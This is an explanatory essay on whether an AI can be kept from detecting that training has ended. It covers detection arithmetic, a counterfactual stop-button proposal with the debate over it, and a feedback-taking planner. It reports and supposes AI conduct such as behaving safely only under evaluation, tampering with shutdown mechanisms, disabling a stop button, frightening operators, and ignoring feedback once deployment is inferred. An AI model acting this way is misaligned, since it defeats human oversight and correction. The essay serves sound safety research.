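# Can an AI Be Kept from Learning How Its Training Differs from Deployment?

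## How an AI could notice that it has left training

Training is the stage at which developers adjust an AI system until it does well on examples, practice tasks or simulated situations. Deployment is the use of the finished system in the real world. Some proposals for safe AI deliberately make the two differ, for instance by fixing in advance how simulated people behave. These proposals work only as long as the deployed system does not notice the difference. It is an open question whether designers can prevent it from noticing by limiting the evidence it receives, especially evidence about people, and how much less useful that limit would make the system.

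This question came up in a forum exchange in late 2021, after the pseudonymous author tailcalled proposed training an AI to respect a stop button by using episodes in which people's wish to press it did not depend on what the AI did. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, objected that real people do react to an AI, so the real world would look different from the training. In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled accepted much of the objection and restated it in terms of evidence leaking to the AI bit by bit. The post also defines an AI as "out of distribution" when it is in a situation that it could reliably tell apart from those it met in training, so a strange situation does not count if nothing marks it as strange.

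### Why training and deployment always differ

The training distribution is the range of situations that a system meets in training, together with how often each comes up. It never matches deployment exactly. Developers collect training data before release, so it cannot include later events. Simulators simplify physics, and simulated customers don't risk real money. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) calls systematic differences between training and test conditions very widely documented. For language models, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, lists some of these differences, including the structure of prompts, the available tools, whether anything carries over from one exchange to the next, and small quirks of formatting.

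An AI operates in one of two conditions, called regimes. The first covers training and testing, because developers control and watch both. The second is deployment.

Most differences between training and deployment are harmless. A translation program, for example, is meant to translate sentences that were not in its training data.

### Mistakes, wrong goals and switches

When a system fails on an unfamiliar input, it is usually because it lacks the skill to handle it. A vision system that has seen only sunny roads may misread a snowy one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralization and contrasts it with goal misgeneralization, in which the system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the best known, an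 agent learned to play a video game with a coin at the end of each level. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the developers had specified the goal correctly, because the agent earned a reward if and only if it collected the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end of the level.

That agent did not detect that it had left training. It followed the same rule, "go to the end", in training and in deployment, and the rule happened to work only in training. Hiding evidence of the difference from the agent would have changed nothing. The natural remedy is to put the coin in more places during training.

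A policy that switches by regime is a different problem. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a system observes into what it does. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a system that estimates the probability that it is under evaluation, behaves safely when the estimate is above some threshold, and follows another policy otherwise. The example is deliberately simple, since in a real network the dependence could be gradual and spread over many internal features. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the ordinary problem of changed inputs, because the task can be the same in both regimes and the response differs because the model classifies the context differently. In the paper's invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer's safety claim allows up to 10% in deployment. If the test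 setting suppresses scheming by twenty percentage points, the deployed rate is 25%, and the test has supported a false claim.

None of this requires consciousness. Vishwarupe and colleagues claim only that an AI's behaviour now depends partly on the setting in which it is tested, and "notice" has the same limited meaning here.

A difference between training and deployment can cause a switch of this kind only if the AI can detect the difference and then changes its behaviour. Preventing either step is enough to prevent the switch. Most alignment research addresses the second step by trying to give the AI aims that hold in both settings, while limiting the AI's evidence about which setting it is in addresses the first.

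### The arithmetic of detection

How much evidence would an AI need? The rule for weighing it is old. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that reached print only long after his death, calls it the factor principle:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a theory are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, before an observation (prior) or after it (posterior). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Turing gives the example of a man who may have died of heart failure, using statistics he admits are unreliable. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Three facts about the man are more common among heart-failure deaths than among others: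 he died in bed (2.67 times as common), his father died of heart failure (2.4 times), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10 times). Together these ratios multiply the odds by 64, so the posterior odds are 16 to 1.

Factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and evidence can be measured by adding it up. Turing measured it in decibans, which use base-10 logarithms. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds. The three facts add exactly six bits to prior log odds of minus two, which gives four.

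An AI can weigh the evidence that it is in deployment in bits. The number of bits an observation provides is the base-2 logarithm of how much more likely the observation is in deployment than in training. Ten bits multiply the odds of deployment by 1,024. An AI that started at even odds would then be 99.9% confident that it was in deployment. One that started at odds of 1,000 to 1 against would be at roughly even odds, and would need another ten bits to reach the same confidence. A network achieves the same effect without doing this calculation explicitly if its behaviour depends on the right cues in the right proportions.

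Now suppose that the regimes differ in a single respect: a coin that lands heads 50% of the time in training lands heads 55% of the time in deployment. A head is 1.1 times as likely in deployment, which makes it worth 0.1375 bits in favour of deployment. A tail is 0.9 times as likely, which makes it worth 0.152 bits in favour of training. In deployment heads come up slightly more often, and the average gain per flip is

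0.55 × 0.1375 − 0.45 × 0.152 ≈ 0.0072 bits

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two coins, and the general formula for coins in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the same value. At that rate, about 1,400 flips yield ten bits. For small gaps, the number of bits per flip falls with the square of the gap, so if the deployment coin landed heads 52.5% of the time, the AI would need about 5,500 flips for the same ten bits.

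Bits measure how far the odds move. Total variation distance, TV for short, shows how often the AI could guess right. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two regimes give to any one event, and for a single flip of these coins it is 0.05. At even prior odds the best rule is to name the regime in which the observation is likelier. *Adaptive detection of Rabi signals under composite hypotheses* (2026), a physics paper with the same decision problem at its base, gives the error of that rule as (1 − TV)/2, so its accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2. After one flip that is 52.5%, barely better than guessing. For longer runs of flips the calculation gives:

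| Flips observed in deployment | Average evidence | Best accuracy at even prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 bits | 52.5% |
| 10 | 0.07 bits | 56% |
| 100 | 0.7 bits | 69% |
| 1,000 | 7 bits | 94% |
| 1,400 | 10 bits | 97% |
| 10,000 | 72 bits | over 99.99% |

Accuracy at 1,400 flips is 97% rather than 99.9% because ten bits is an average. Some runs yield far less, and in about 3% of runs the evidence still points the wrong way. Accuracy can also stay the same while evidence accumulates. Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook *Information Theory* (2023) describes a symmetric case in which a second independent observation doesn't improve accuracy. If one coin lands heads 45% of the time and another 55%, you can guess which one is being flipped with 55% accuracy after either one flip or two, because the second flip either agrees with the first or produces a tie. Over a long run, the leaks still add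 up. Santos-Grueiro similarly argues that in AI evaluation, weak or noisy cues may be enough for reliable switching when a system pools them over time.

Evidence adds up in this way only if the pieces are independent of each other within each regime, which was Turing's own condition. A wrong date that appears in every message provides its bits once, however often the AI reads it. Evidence also cannot accumulate if the difference between the regimes is exactly zero. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) studies an outside tester trying to tell a clean deployed model from a tampered one, and proves that N samples give the tester an advantage of at most N × TV. (The advantage is the difference in how often the tester says "tampered" in the two cases.) The bound is loose. For the coin, it allows an advantage of 0.5 after ten flips, when the true figure is about 0.13. But if TV is zero, the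 advantage is zero for every N, however patient or intelligent the tester is. The same mathematics applies to an AI trying to identify its regime, so the AI could not succeed if the regimes were identical in everything it observes. Designers cannot make them identical, but they can control how quickly evidence leaks and for how long.

### What processing cannot add

Mutual information measures a leak as the number of bits by which the observations reduce uncertainty about the regime, averaged over both regimes. Unlike the evidence in the coin example, which can grow without limit, it can never exceed one bit if both regimes are equally likely at the start, because there is only one bit of uncertainty to remove. A single flip of the coin carries about 0.0018 bits of mutual information, a quarter of the 0.0072 bits above.

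The measure is useful because of a theorem, the data-processing inequality, which Polyanskiy and Wu prove in a general form. If the regime affects an AI's actions only through its observations, then the actions carry no more information about the regime than the observations do. A more capable system may extract more of that information, but never more than the observations contain. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to tests of AI systems. The less the observations reveal about the regime, the less behaviour can differ between test and deployment, though any leak above zero leaves room for some difference. Santos-Grueiro also derives an upper bound on the difference in risk.

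These results are upper bounds, and real systems may fall well below them. Santos-Grueiro assumes a worst-case agent that exploits all the regime information available, and says that practical systems need not be so capable. One possible reason is that the likelihood ratio requires some idea of what *both* regimes look like, and a system in training has seen only one. It has to form its expectations about deployment from other sources, such as documents that describe the real world or general knowledge of how people behave. Without those, its inputs may contain evidence that it cannot recognize.

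An AI that can ask questions or try things out can raise the ceiling itself, because the observations include everything it learns by acting.

Current language models get plenty of evidence about which regime they are in. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the AI developer Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. In real conversations with users who had agreed to the analysis, the rate was under 1%. Someone who saw such a sign inside the model would gain more than 4.7 bits of evidence in favour of "test", about as much as 650 flips of the coin give on average. The comparison is imperfect because programming problems and everyday chats differ in much besides the regime. But any information about the regime in the model's internal state had to come from its inputs.

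### Where designers can set a limit

"Information bottleneck" here means any limit on the evidence that reaches an AI or stays inside it. In machine learning, the phrase also names the objective of compressing one signal as far as possible while keeping its information about another. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) introduced that objective.

Designers can set such a limit in four places:

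- The training environment. They can bring simulated situations closer to real ones, or vary them so widely that reality looks like one more variation. This reduces the total variation distance itself.
- The training data. They can leave out material from which the AI would learn what deployment looks like, or what people are like. The inputs then carry as much evidence as before, and the AI is worse at reading it.
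- The inputs at test time. They can build tests out of material from real use and remove the cues that give a test away.
- The network's internal state. They can train the network to discard regime evidence somewhere between input and action. If the discarding is complete, and no other path carries the same evidence around that point, the data-processing inequality guarantees that later stages cannot recover it.

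All four share the same difficulty. Evidence about whether the AI is in training or deployment is rarely labelled as such, and the AI also needs much of it for its work. For example, an assistant can learn from a user's irritated reply that its last answer was bad, but the reply also suggests that the user is a real person.

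## A stop button trained with fixed human reactions

A stop button lets people shut down an AI that is doing something they don't want. It works only if the AI leaves the button alone and lets people decide for themselves whether to press it. Simple programs can't interfere with the button. The problem, according to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), comes from systems capable enough to disable the shutdown code, talk their operators out of pressing the button, or build a new agent that has no button. Almost any goal gives such a system a reason to do these things, because it will usually achieve more of the goal if it keeps running. The paper calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down.

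*ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a way to test how AI agents respond to shutdown requests, cites experiments in which some models resisted shutdown by tampering with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### Why a reward for stopping is not enough

An obvious remedy is to reward the AI for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues study this in a model with three steps: the AI acts, people press the button or don't, and the AI acts again. The AI receives its ordinary score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward if somebody does and it shuts down. They prove that the AI has an incentive to prevent the press if the fixed reward is too small, and to provoke one if it is too large.

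Suppose the ordinary score is 10 and people press the button half the time. The AI can deceive them into pressing it only 10% of the time, but doing so lowers the ordinary score to 9. With a shutdown reward of c, honest behaviour earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c on average and deception earns 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so deception earns more whenever c is below 7.75. If the AI can also frighten people into pressing 90% of the time, again lowering the ordinary score to 9, this earns more than honest behaviour whenever c is above 10.25. Honest behaviour earns the most when c is between these values. This range shrinks as the loss of score from manipulation gets smaller, and if manipulation doesn't lower the score at all, the reward has to be exactly 10.

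A reward of exactly 10 makes the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. The Arbital reference entry *Utility indifference* describes a research programme based on this idea. The programme looks for ways to give an AI two goals and a switch between them, so that the AI preserves the switch and tries neither to cause nor to prevent its use. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that the AI not try to cause a shutdown, because it may be good for an AI to encourage people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

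Other approaches also have drawbacks, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reviews several of them. In the "off-switch game", an AI accepts shutdown because it is trying to serve a person's interests and isn't sure what they are. This requires an AI that already tries to serve people's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Thornley proposes having the AI compare only futures of the same length, so that it gains nothing by extending its own running time. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this can make the AI perform worse.

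### Fixing what people want

In late 2021 tailcalled suggested another route in a post called *Stop button*. Instead of adjusting the reward until the AI is indifferent to people's wishes, designers would set those wishes themselves during training, so that nothing the AI does can change them. The AI's policy maximises

U = B_s + V_f

B records whether someone presses the button and the AI then shuts down, for example within a minute. V is the AI's ordinary goal, which may be unsafe. The subscripts s and f mark two kinds of training episode. In a stop episode (s), the designers make a person try to press the button. In a run episode (f), they make sure that nobody tries. Setting what people want or do in an episode regardless of what the AI does is a counterfactual intervention.

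Training would take place inside a learned world model with two parts, one that predicts physical events and one that predicts what people do. The parts would interact only through people's bodies. The physical part would supply what a person perceives, and the person part would move the body. Designers would replace the person part with a version in which people want to press the button or one in which they never do. They would run each scenario both ways, then adjust the policy to raise B in the stop episode and V in the run episode. A stop episode can look like a run episode for a while, so the AI can't tell at the start which it is in. The post concedes that this requires a far better world model than anyone had in 2021.

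Some invented numbers show what the formula rewards. Let V range from 0 to 1. Suppose people sometimes trip or come too late, so that only 95% of attempts to press the button succeed. Suppose also that accidental presses reduce the AI's V by 0.01 on average.

| What the AI does | B_s | V_f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally and leaves the button alone | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| Disables the button | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
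| Presses the button itself straight away | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Spends effort persuading people not to press | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| Watches people closely and presses the button for them | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.88 |
| Builds a second machine to pursue V | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

Disabling the button gains the AI almost nothing in run episodes, where the button is pressed only by accident, and loses it everything in stop episodes. If the AI presses the button itself, it gives up V in run episodes and gains little in stop episodes, where a person was about to press it anyway. The AI gains nothing by persuading people, because the designers have fixed in advance what people want. The button also gives the AI no reason to hide bad intentions from its operators, although tailcalled notes that V may give it other reasons to do so.

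The two highest totals in the table belong to flaws that tailcalled concedes. The AI would build an elaborate system to monitor people for any wish to stop it, because people sometimes try to press the button and fail. It would also have no incentive to make its other machines stop when it does. In one scenario that the post scores, the AI shuts down on request while its drones carry on and kill everyone, and this outcome rates high on both terms. In the comments, tailcalled called this delegation problem the main flaw and blamed it on the lack of a good impact measure, a way to score how much an AI changes the world. A stranger side effect is that the AI gains by keeping people alive, even in terrible conditions, because the dead can't show that they want to stop it.

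The two terms also need to be similar in size. If V ran from 0 to 100 in the table, leaving the button alone would score 90.95 and disabling it would score 91. One commenter raised this problem, and tailcalled agreed that designers would have to balance the terms.

### Finding out which intervention is running

Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper, made two objections in the comments. One concerns behaviour inside training. The right action depends on whether the AI is in a stop episode or a run episode, so it benefits from finding out early, and tailcalled agreed that it does. Soares pointed out that it could easily do so by frightening people and watching how they react. If they rush to the button, the AI is in a stop episode and should shut down. If they don't, something must be holding them back, so it is in a run episode and can pursue V without interruption. This policy could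 score well in training, but in deployment the AI would start by frightening its operators.

In a reply, tailcalled corrected a mistake in the post, which had suggested letting people behave naturally for part of an episode before the intervention began. In the corrected version, people never react naturally to the AI when it comes to the button. They start out unwilling to press it, and in stop episodes they become willing at a moment the AI can't influence. Frightening them doesn't make them willing any sooner, so the AI learns just as much by waiting and watching.

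Soares then tried several variants in which coin tosses at unknown times decide whether people want to press the button. He argued that if the interventions follow natural behaviour wherever possible, the AI still benefits from frightening people. He had more trouble with a version in which chance alone determines, at every moment, how strongly people want to stop the AI. He wrote that he couldn't break it in thirty seconds and counted that as progress. But tailcalled pointed out that over an endless series of tosses, people would almost certainly want to press the button at some point, so the AI would press it at once. Soares still accepted the underlying idea that an AI has no reason to deceive people about its aims if it assumes it can't affect whether they want to shut it down.

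Designers can therefore answer the objection about frightening people, at least in outline, by fixing people's wishes completely and for the whole episode. This makes the training less realistic, though, because real people's wishes do depend on what an AI does. Soares compared the proposal with an idea already familiar at his institute, in which a hidden variable, independent of the AI's actions, determines whether it should shut down. He thought tailcalled's version was better in that it gave the AI a reason to keep the button available, but that it also gave the AI a less accurate and more brittle picture of the world.

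Soares noted that anyone could win money from an AI with this false picture by betting with it on whether people would want to shut it down once it acted alarmingly. In tailcalled's example, someone offers the AI $100,000 to do something very unsafe, and the AI accepts because it expects nobody to shut it down in response.

### What happens when no intervention is running

The other objection is that in deployment nobody has fixed what the operators want. They watch the AI and react to what it does. Soares imagined the AI looking for the usual intervention, finding none and concluding, "I bet that I'm out of training and in the real world, finally."

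He described two possible outcomes. If training had given the AI exactly the intended goal, that goal would be undefined in a world without interventions. The AI might then prepare for the interventions to return and stop people from shutting it down in the meantime. If training had left it with a loose collection of tendencies, it would follow whichever of them still applied. In both cases, its good behaviour in training would no longer be a reason to expect good behaviour now.

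According to tailcalled, training would not teach the AI that alarming behaviour can affect whether people try to press the button. Designers train a neural network by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to its parameters, each in the direction that improves its score. In the proposed episodes, alarming behaviour never affects whether people try to press the button, so none of these changes teaches the AI that it has such an influence. The AI might learn elsewhere that people generally react to events around them, but every training episode would contradict this rule for the button, and the network would learn an exception.

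Soares replied that training can produce abilities it never directly rewards. Evolution never selected for the invention of condoms, which reduce the number of descendants. It selected for general ingenuity and the enjoyment of sex, which together led people to invent them. An AI that learns to run a factory well will likewise learn to work out what is going on when something surprises it, and it will apply this habit to its operators' behaviour. A sufficiently intelligent AI in training would conclude that physics explains everything it observes except for a strange force acting on the operators' brains. In deployment, the absence of that force would be one of many signs that training was over.

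Neither tailcalled nor Soares fully conceded. tailcalled answered that most people live comfortably with exceptions to their general theories, and that neural networks should do so even more easily because they have plenty of spare connections and gradient descent doesn't reflect on what it is doing. tailcalled added that the better an AI understood the training world, the worse it would understand the real one. Soares said he was generally suspicious of any safety method that depends on an AI never working out a true fact, and that people who propose such a method should state the assumption openly.

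tailcalled did give up one assumption from the earlier replies, that a situation is safely inside the training distribution if its probability there is high enough. A policy can fail badly on a situation that is at least as likely as the ones it handles well. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 30 flips is 30 heads. A method that estimates the coin's bias from the flips would conclude from that sequence that the coin always lands heads, even if the method works well on nearly every other sequence.

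The thread contains no experiment, so these were predictions about systems that didn't exist yet. The gradient argument is sound for a policy that learns about people only from the modified episodes. It is weaker for the system the post describes, which has to contain a good model of human behaviour before designers can replace that model with altered versions. If the deployed AI can consult the original model when it plans, it has access to the fact that people react to it. Designers could cut off that access, but the AI would then plan badly wherever its plans depended on how people behave. The kind of exception tailcalled expects might still hold in an AI that has this knowledge, because an AI can have a fact available without using it in every decision.

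### What the AI sees before it stops

A further defence doesn't require the AI to be permanently ignorant. If people turned against the AI in deployment, tailcalled argued, they would try to stop it and it would quickly shut down. By then it would have received only a few bits of evidence that people react to it, too few to take it out of distribution. In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled calls the stop button a one-bit problem. The AI shuts down at the first indication that someone wants it to, even if that person then changes their mind, which tailcalled considers "probably fine for a stop button under some conditions".

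"One bit" describes the decision to stop or continue, but a single attempt to press the button can give the AI much more evidence about whether it is in deployment. Suppose that training episodes last 1,000 minutes, and that in stop episodes the attempt is equally likely to begin in any minute. Suppose also that in deployment, people always try to press the button in the minute after the AI does something alarming. The timing of such an attempt is then 1,000 times as likely in deployment as in training, which is about ten bits of evidence for deployment.

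Even so, those ten bits may do no harm. If each stop episode contains one alarming act, then in about 1,000 of every million stop episodes the attempt to stop the AI will directly follow that act by coincidence. A policy that ignored such attempts would lose points in these episodes, so training pushes the AI to stop when this happens. It will then have shut down before a second well-timed attempt could arrive. This is a better defence of the stop button than the claim that the AI receives only a few bits, and it fits the rule tailcalled eventually proposed, that what happens in deployment should not look like an astronomical coincidence by the standards of training.

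However, the defence depends on the AI still being in distribution when the first attempt comes. If the AI has already worked out from other evidence that it is deployed, its training gives no assurance that it will stop.

### Evidence that arrives before anyone objects

An AI may run for a long time before anyone tries to stop it. At first, the lack of an attempt is only weak evidence that the AI is deployed. Run episodes, in which nobody tries to stop the AI, make up half of training, so a period without an attempt is at most twice as likely in deployment as in training. That is at most one bit of evidence. This limit holds only until the AI has run for longer than a training episode. After that, the elapsed time is itself evidence that the AI is not in training, provided that it can keep track of time.

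Even if the AI never detects deployment, a long period without a stop attempt can also give it a reason to disable the button. Suppose that in stop episodes, the chance that no attempt has yet been made halves every year. An AI that starts at even odds between a stop episode and a run episode will, after seven years without an attempt, put the odds at 128 to 1 in favour of a run episode. With the numbers in the table, disabling the button loses 0.95 in a stop episode and gains 0.01 in a run episode. If those amounts stay the same, disabling it has the higher expected value once the odds pass 95 to 1, after about six and a half years.

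Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the original post, made this point without the numbers, saying that the AI would destroy the button once it was confident that nobody really wanted to shut it down. tailcalled granted that this would happen if training episodes were long enough to cover whole plans. Shorter episodes avoid the problem but leave it unclear how the AI should behave when it runs for longer than an episode. tailcalled also suggested optimising each action separately, so that the AI always prepares for both kinds of episode and never settles on one, though this might cause other problems. *ShutdownMod* inserts shutdown requests at different points in recorded runs of AI agents, so testers could look for such a decline by comparing how an agent responds early and late in the same task.

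Most human reactions to an AI don't involve a stop button. People complain, look worried, repeat an instruction or say thank you. Designers who fix only the simulated people's wish to press the button must still decide how those people react in these smaller ways. If the smaller reactions stay natural, the AI learns in training that people respond to it, but it also sees horrified operators who, for no apparent reason, never reach for the button. If designers fix the smaller reactions too, every real complaint in deployment is a little evidence that training is over. Even if each reaction gave only as much evidence as one flip of the slightly biased coin in the previous section, the AI would gain ten bits from about 1,400 reactions. An assistant that had 100 exchanges a day would collect them in two weeks. A real complaint would probably reveal much more than a coin flip, since it usually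 mentions what the AI has just done.

An AI could also gather this evidence on purpose. Soares noted that in some versions of the training, it would have an incentive to keep test subjects around and check whether their wishes still depended on its actions. It could do this with provocations too mild to make anyone press the button.

Designers could try to close this leak by treating any sign of displeasure as a request to stop, but this would make the AI far less useful. If one exchange in 100 drew a complaint, the AI would shut down after 100 exchanges on average, and somebody would have to restart it. The leak might also remain if operators restarted the AI with its memory intact, because it would keep the evidence from each earlier shutdown, and coincidences that were harmless individually would accumulate.

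Some evidence that an AI has left training doesn't come from human reactions. Under tailcalled's proposal, the AI is trained inside a learned model of the world, which will differ from the real world in its physics and in much else. The AI can notice these differences in its first minute of deployment, while its operators have no objections, so requiring it to stop at the first objection doesn't limit this evidence.

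Whether differences between training and deployment, such as unfamiliar physics, affect the stop button depends on what else the AI knows. A policy that knows only its training episodes might detect the unfamiliar physics but keep treating people exactly as before, because it hasn't learned that unfamiliar physics goes with operators who react to the policy. An AI with general knowledge of how developers train AI systems could make that connection before anyone had reacted to it.

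## A meetup planner that takes repeated feedback

Most useful systems need more than the single signal that a stop button takes from people. On 6 December 2021, in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled asked whether the stop-button method, which fixes people's wishes during training, would also work for an AI that has to keep adjusting to feedback. The example is an AI that plans the food for a meetup. If guests find an ingredient ethically objectionable, the planner should stop ordering it, and it should keep adjusting for as long as people give feedback. tailcalled concluded that the method has serious problems here and found no repair that seemed to scale.

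### What the planner learns to listen for

At the start of each training episode, the designers pick a random food, such as pizza, chili con carne or a vegetable stir-fry, which tailcalled calls E. They then make the simulated guests say at random moments that they want E, and give random reasons. The designers never tell the planner which food they picked, but they reward it if the guests end up eating that food.

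Such a planner has an incentive to listen to the guests but not to manipulate them, because what they say is its only evidence about E, and it can't change E by arguing with them. If E is stir-fry, a planner that serves pizza loses the reward even if everyone eats the pizza happily.

Real guests tend to object right after the planner suggests something they dislike. One such objection could be a coincidence, but after several, the theory that guests react to the planner's suggestions explains the timing far better than chance does.

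tailcalled argues that the planner would then stop treating objections as evidence of what it gets rewarded for. In training, an objection to meat was worth heeding because E had caused it. If the planner's own suggestion caused the objection, then E didn't, and the objection reveals nothing about E.

A person would see no conflict in saying that a guest objects to beef chili both because the planner suggested it and because the guest doesn't eat beef. The planner might come to the same view. But suggestions never cause objections in training, so the planner has never practiced interpreting objections with both causes or been rewarded for doing so correctly. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that training doesn't determine how the planner responds to real objections, which is weaker than tailcalled's conclusion.

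The planner might work out that people react to it. In the exchange with Soares, tailcalled had expected a network simply to learn an exception for the behaviour that designers had fixed, but the December post keeps that answer only for some cases. Some human behaviour is nearly universal, and some is too chaotic to predict. In between are personal quirks, which a planner can predict only by extrapolating from what the same person did before. A capable planner will probably learn to do this because it is useful, and the same skill would let it learn that one guest complains whenever it proposes meat. Training may bias the planner against using the skill on talk about food, but such a bias can be a matter of degree, and enough evidence would overcome it.

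### How five objections outweigh the training

tailcalled gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Call an objection "matched" if it comes right after a suggestion that it applies to. In training, where the timing is random, 10% of objections match by chance. In deployment 80% match, and the rest come from guests who remember something later.

A matched objection is eight times as likely in deployment as in training, which makes it worth 3 bits in favour of deployment. An unmatched one has a probability of 20% in deployment and 90% in training, which makes it worth about 2.2 bits in favour of training. In deployment the average gain per objection is

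0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2.17 ≈ 2 bits

One objection thus gives about as much evidence as 270 flips of the slightly biased coin in the first section. If the planner starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against being deployed, it needs ten bits of evidence to reach even odds, or about five objections. Another five make it roughly 99.9% confident that it is deployed, and planning a single dinner for a few fussy guests could produce enough objections.

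Suppose a planner acts on every objection until it has received five matched ones in a row, then ignores any that follow. The table shows the chance that all the objections in a run are matched, and the odds of deployment after such a run.

| Objections, all matched | Chance in training | Chance in deployment | Odds of deployment, starting from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 1 to 125 |
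| 2 | 1% | 64% | 1 to 16 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 51% | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 41% | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 33% | 33 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 26% | 262 to 1 |

In training episodes with five objections each, this planner changes its behaviour in one episode in 100,000 (0.1⁵). Even if it loses the whole reward in that episode, its average score drops by only 0.001%. Longer episodes help little. With twenty objections, a run of five matched ones occurs in about one training episode in 7,000, but in 92% of deployments.

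tailcalled makes the same argument in words. Training will sometimes produce scenes in which people seem to react to the AI, purely because the intervention happened to change at a critical moment. An AI that treats these scenes as real reactions loses reward. But the chance of several such coincidences in a row falls exponentially, so the training does little to discourage an AI from changing its mind after a handful.

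A theorem and some experiments support the claim that training barely corrects mistakes in rare situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies situations that distinguish two goals, such as a maze in which the cheese is not in its usual corner. In every other maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" produce the same behaviour. Real training stops a little short of the best possible average score, by an amount ε on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem shows that if such distinguishing situations make up no more than a fraction ε of training, a policy with the wrong goal can still score within ε of the best.

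The experiments used simulated mice in three kinds of maze and varied the share of telling mazes from 10% down to 0.001%, which is also the chance of five matched objections in a row. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, the mice needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in two of the three kinds of maze, and about 1% in the third.

These mice had the wrong goal from the start and never detected a change of regime, so the experiments don't show that a planner would switch. The arithmetic doesn't show it either, because a planner gains nothing in training by ignoring people after five matched objections. The theorem also concerns only which policies training allows. Whether a network would end up with such a policy depends on how far its general knowledge of people carries over to a topic on which training contradicts that knowledge. Tailcalled and Soares disagreed about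 the same thing in the case of the stop button. With repeated feedback, there is much less in the training to count against Soares's side.

### Why the stop button escapes

The stop button involves only the first row of the table, where coincidences are still common enough for training to correct mistakes. The planner has to carry on after the first objection, and each further objection puts it in situations that are ten times rarer in training.

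This is why tailcalled has a rule against astronomical coincidences. When designers score an AI over a range of imagined possibilities, those possibilities should have the same statistical properties as what really happens. Otherwise the AI could behave quite differently in reality without that affecting its score.

The rule requires more than familiar events. Each objection in the example, including the matched ones, is ordinary in training, but the pattern is rare. Running more episodes of the same kind doesn't help, because the share with the pattern stays the same. This is why tailcalled says the approach gets "exponentially worse" once people need to give the AI more than one bit of instruction.

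### What it costs to limit the feedback

Each objection makes the planner more useful but also leaks information about its regime. If the planner has 16 dishes to choose from and each objection rules out half of the remaining dishes, it needs four objections to find the right one, and they leak about eight bits. If each objection rules out only one dish, it may need 15, which leak about 30 bits. A planner that could receive only one objection in its lifetime would be nearly useless, though about as safe as the stop button.

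Designers could instead try to make each objection less revealing. For example, a program could delay each objection by a random amount of time. If this lowered the share of matched objections from 80% to 20%, the average leak would fall to about 0.06 bits, and the planner would need about 150 objections to collect ten bits. But the planner would sometimes order the beef before receiving the objection that nobody wanted any.

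The wording of a complaint can be a clue as well as its timing. "Please, not chili again" reveals what the speaker is reacting to, however late it arrives. A stricter program could reduce every complaint to a short entry such as "no beef", but the planner would then lose the guest's reasons, which might have helped it guess that the guest wouldn't want lamb either.

### Scoring the worst case

Rare episodes count for so little because the training score is an average. tailcalled considered scoring the AI on its worst episode instead. A planner that ignored its guests after five matched objections would then get a terrible score, however rare that episode was. But tailcalled rejected the idea because the worst cases are likely to be extreme and unhelpful. If every shop and restaurant is closed in one episode, every planner scores zero in it, and the designers can't use the worst-case score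 to choose between them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem by using regret, the gap between a policy's score in a situation and the best possible score there. When everything is closed, every planner has zero regret, but a planner that ignores its guests when it could have fed them well has large regret. They confirm that training for the best worst-case score can produce a wrong goal if some situations are hopeless. They also prove that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score in deployment is within ε of the best, as long as deployment contains only situations that the training could have included.

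In practice, a second program, the adversary, looks for situations with high regret and gives them to the learner. Every version tested taught the mice to find the cheese when only 1% of mazes had it away from the corner. The strongest version worked in all three settings at every share above zero, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score in each maze. When the program had to estimate that score from experience, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex setting, where the mice had to collect keys and open chests.

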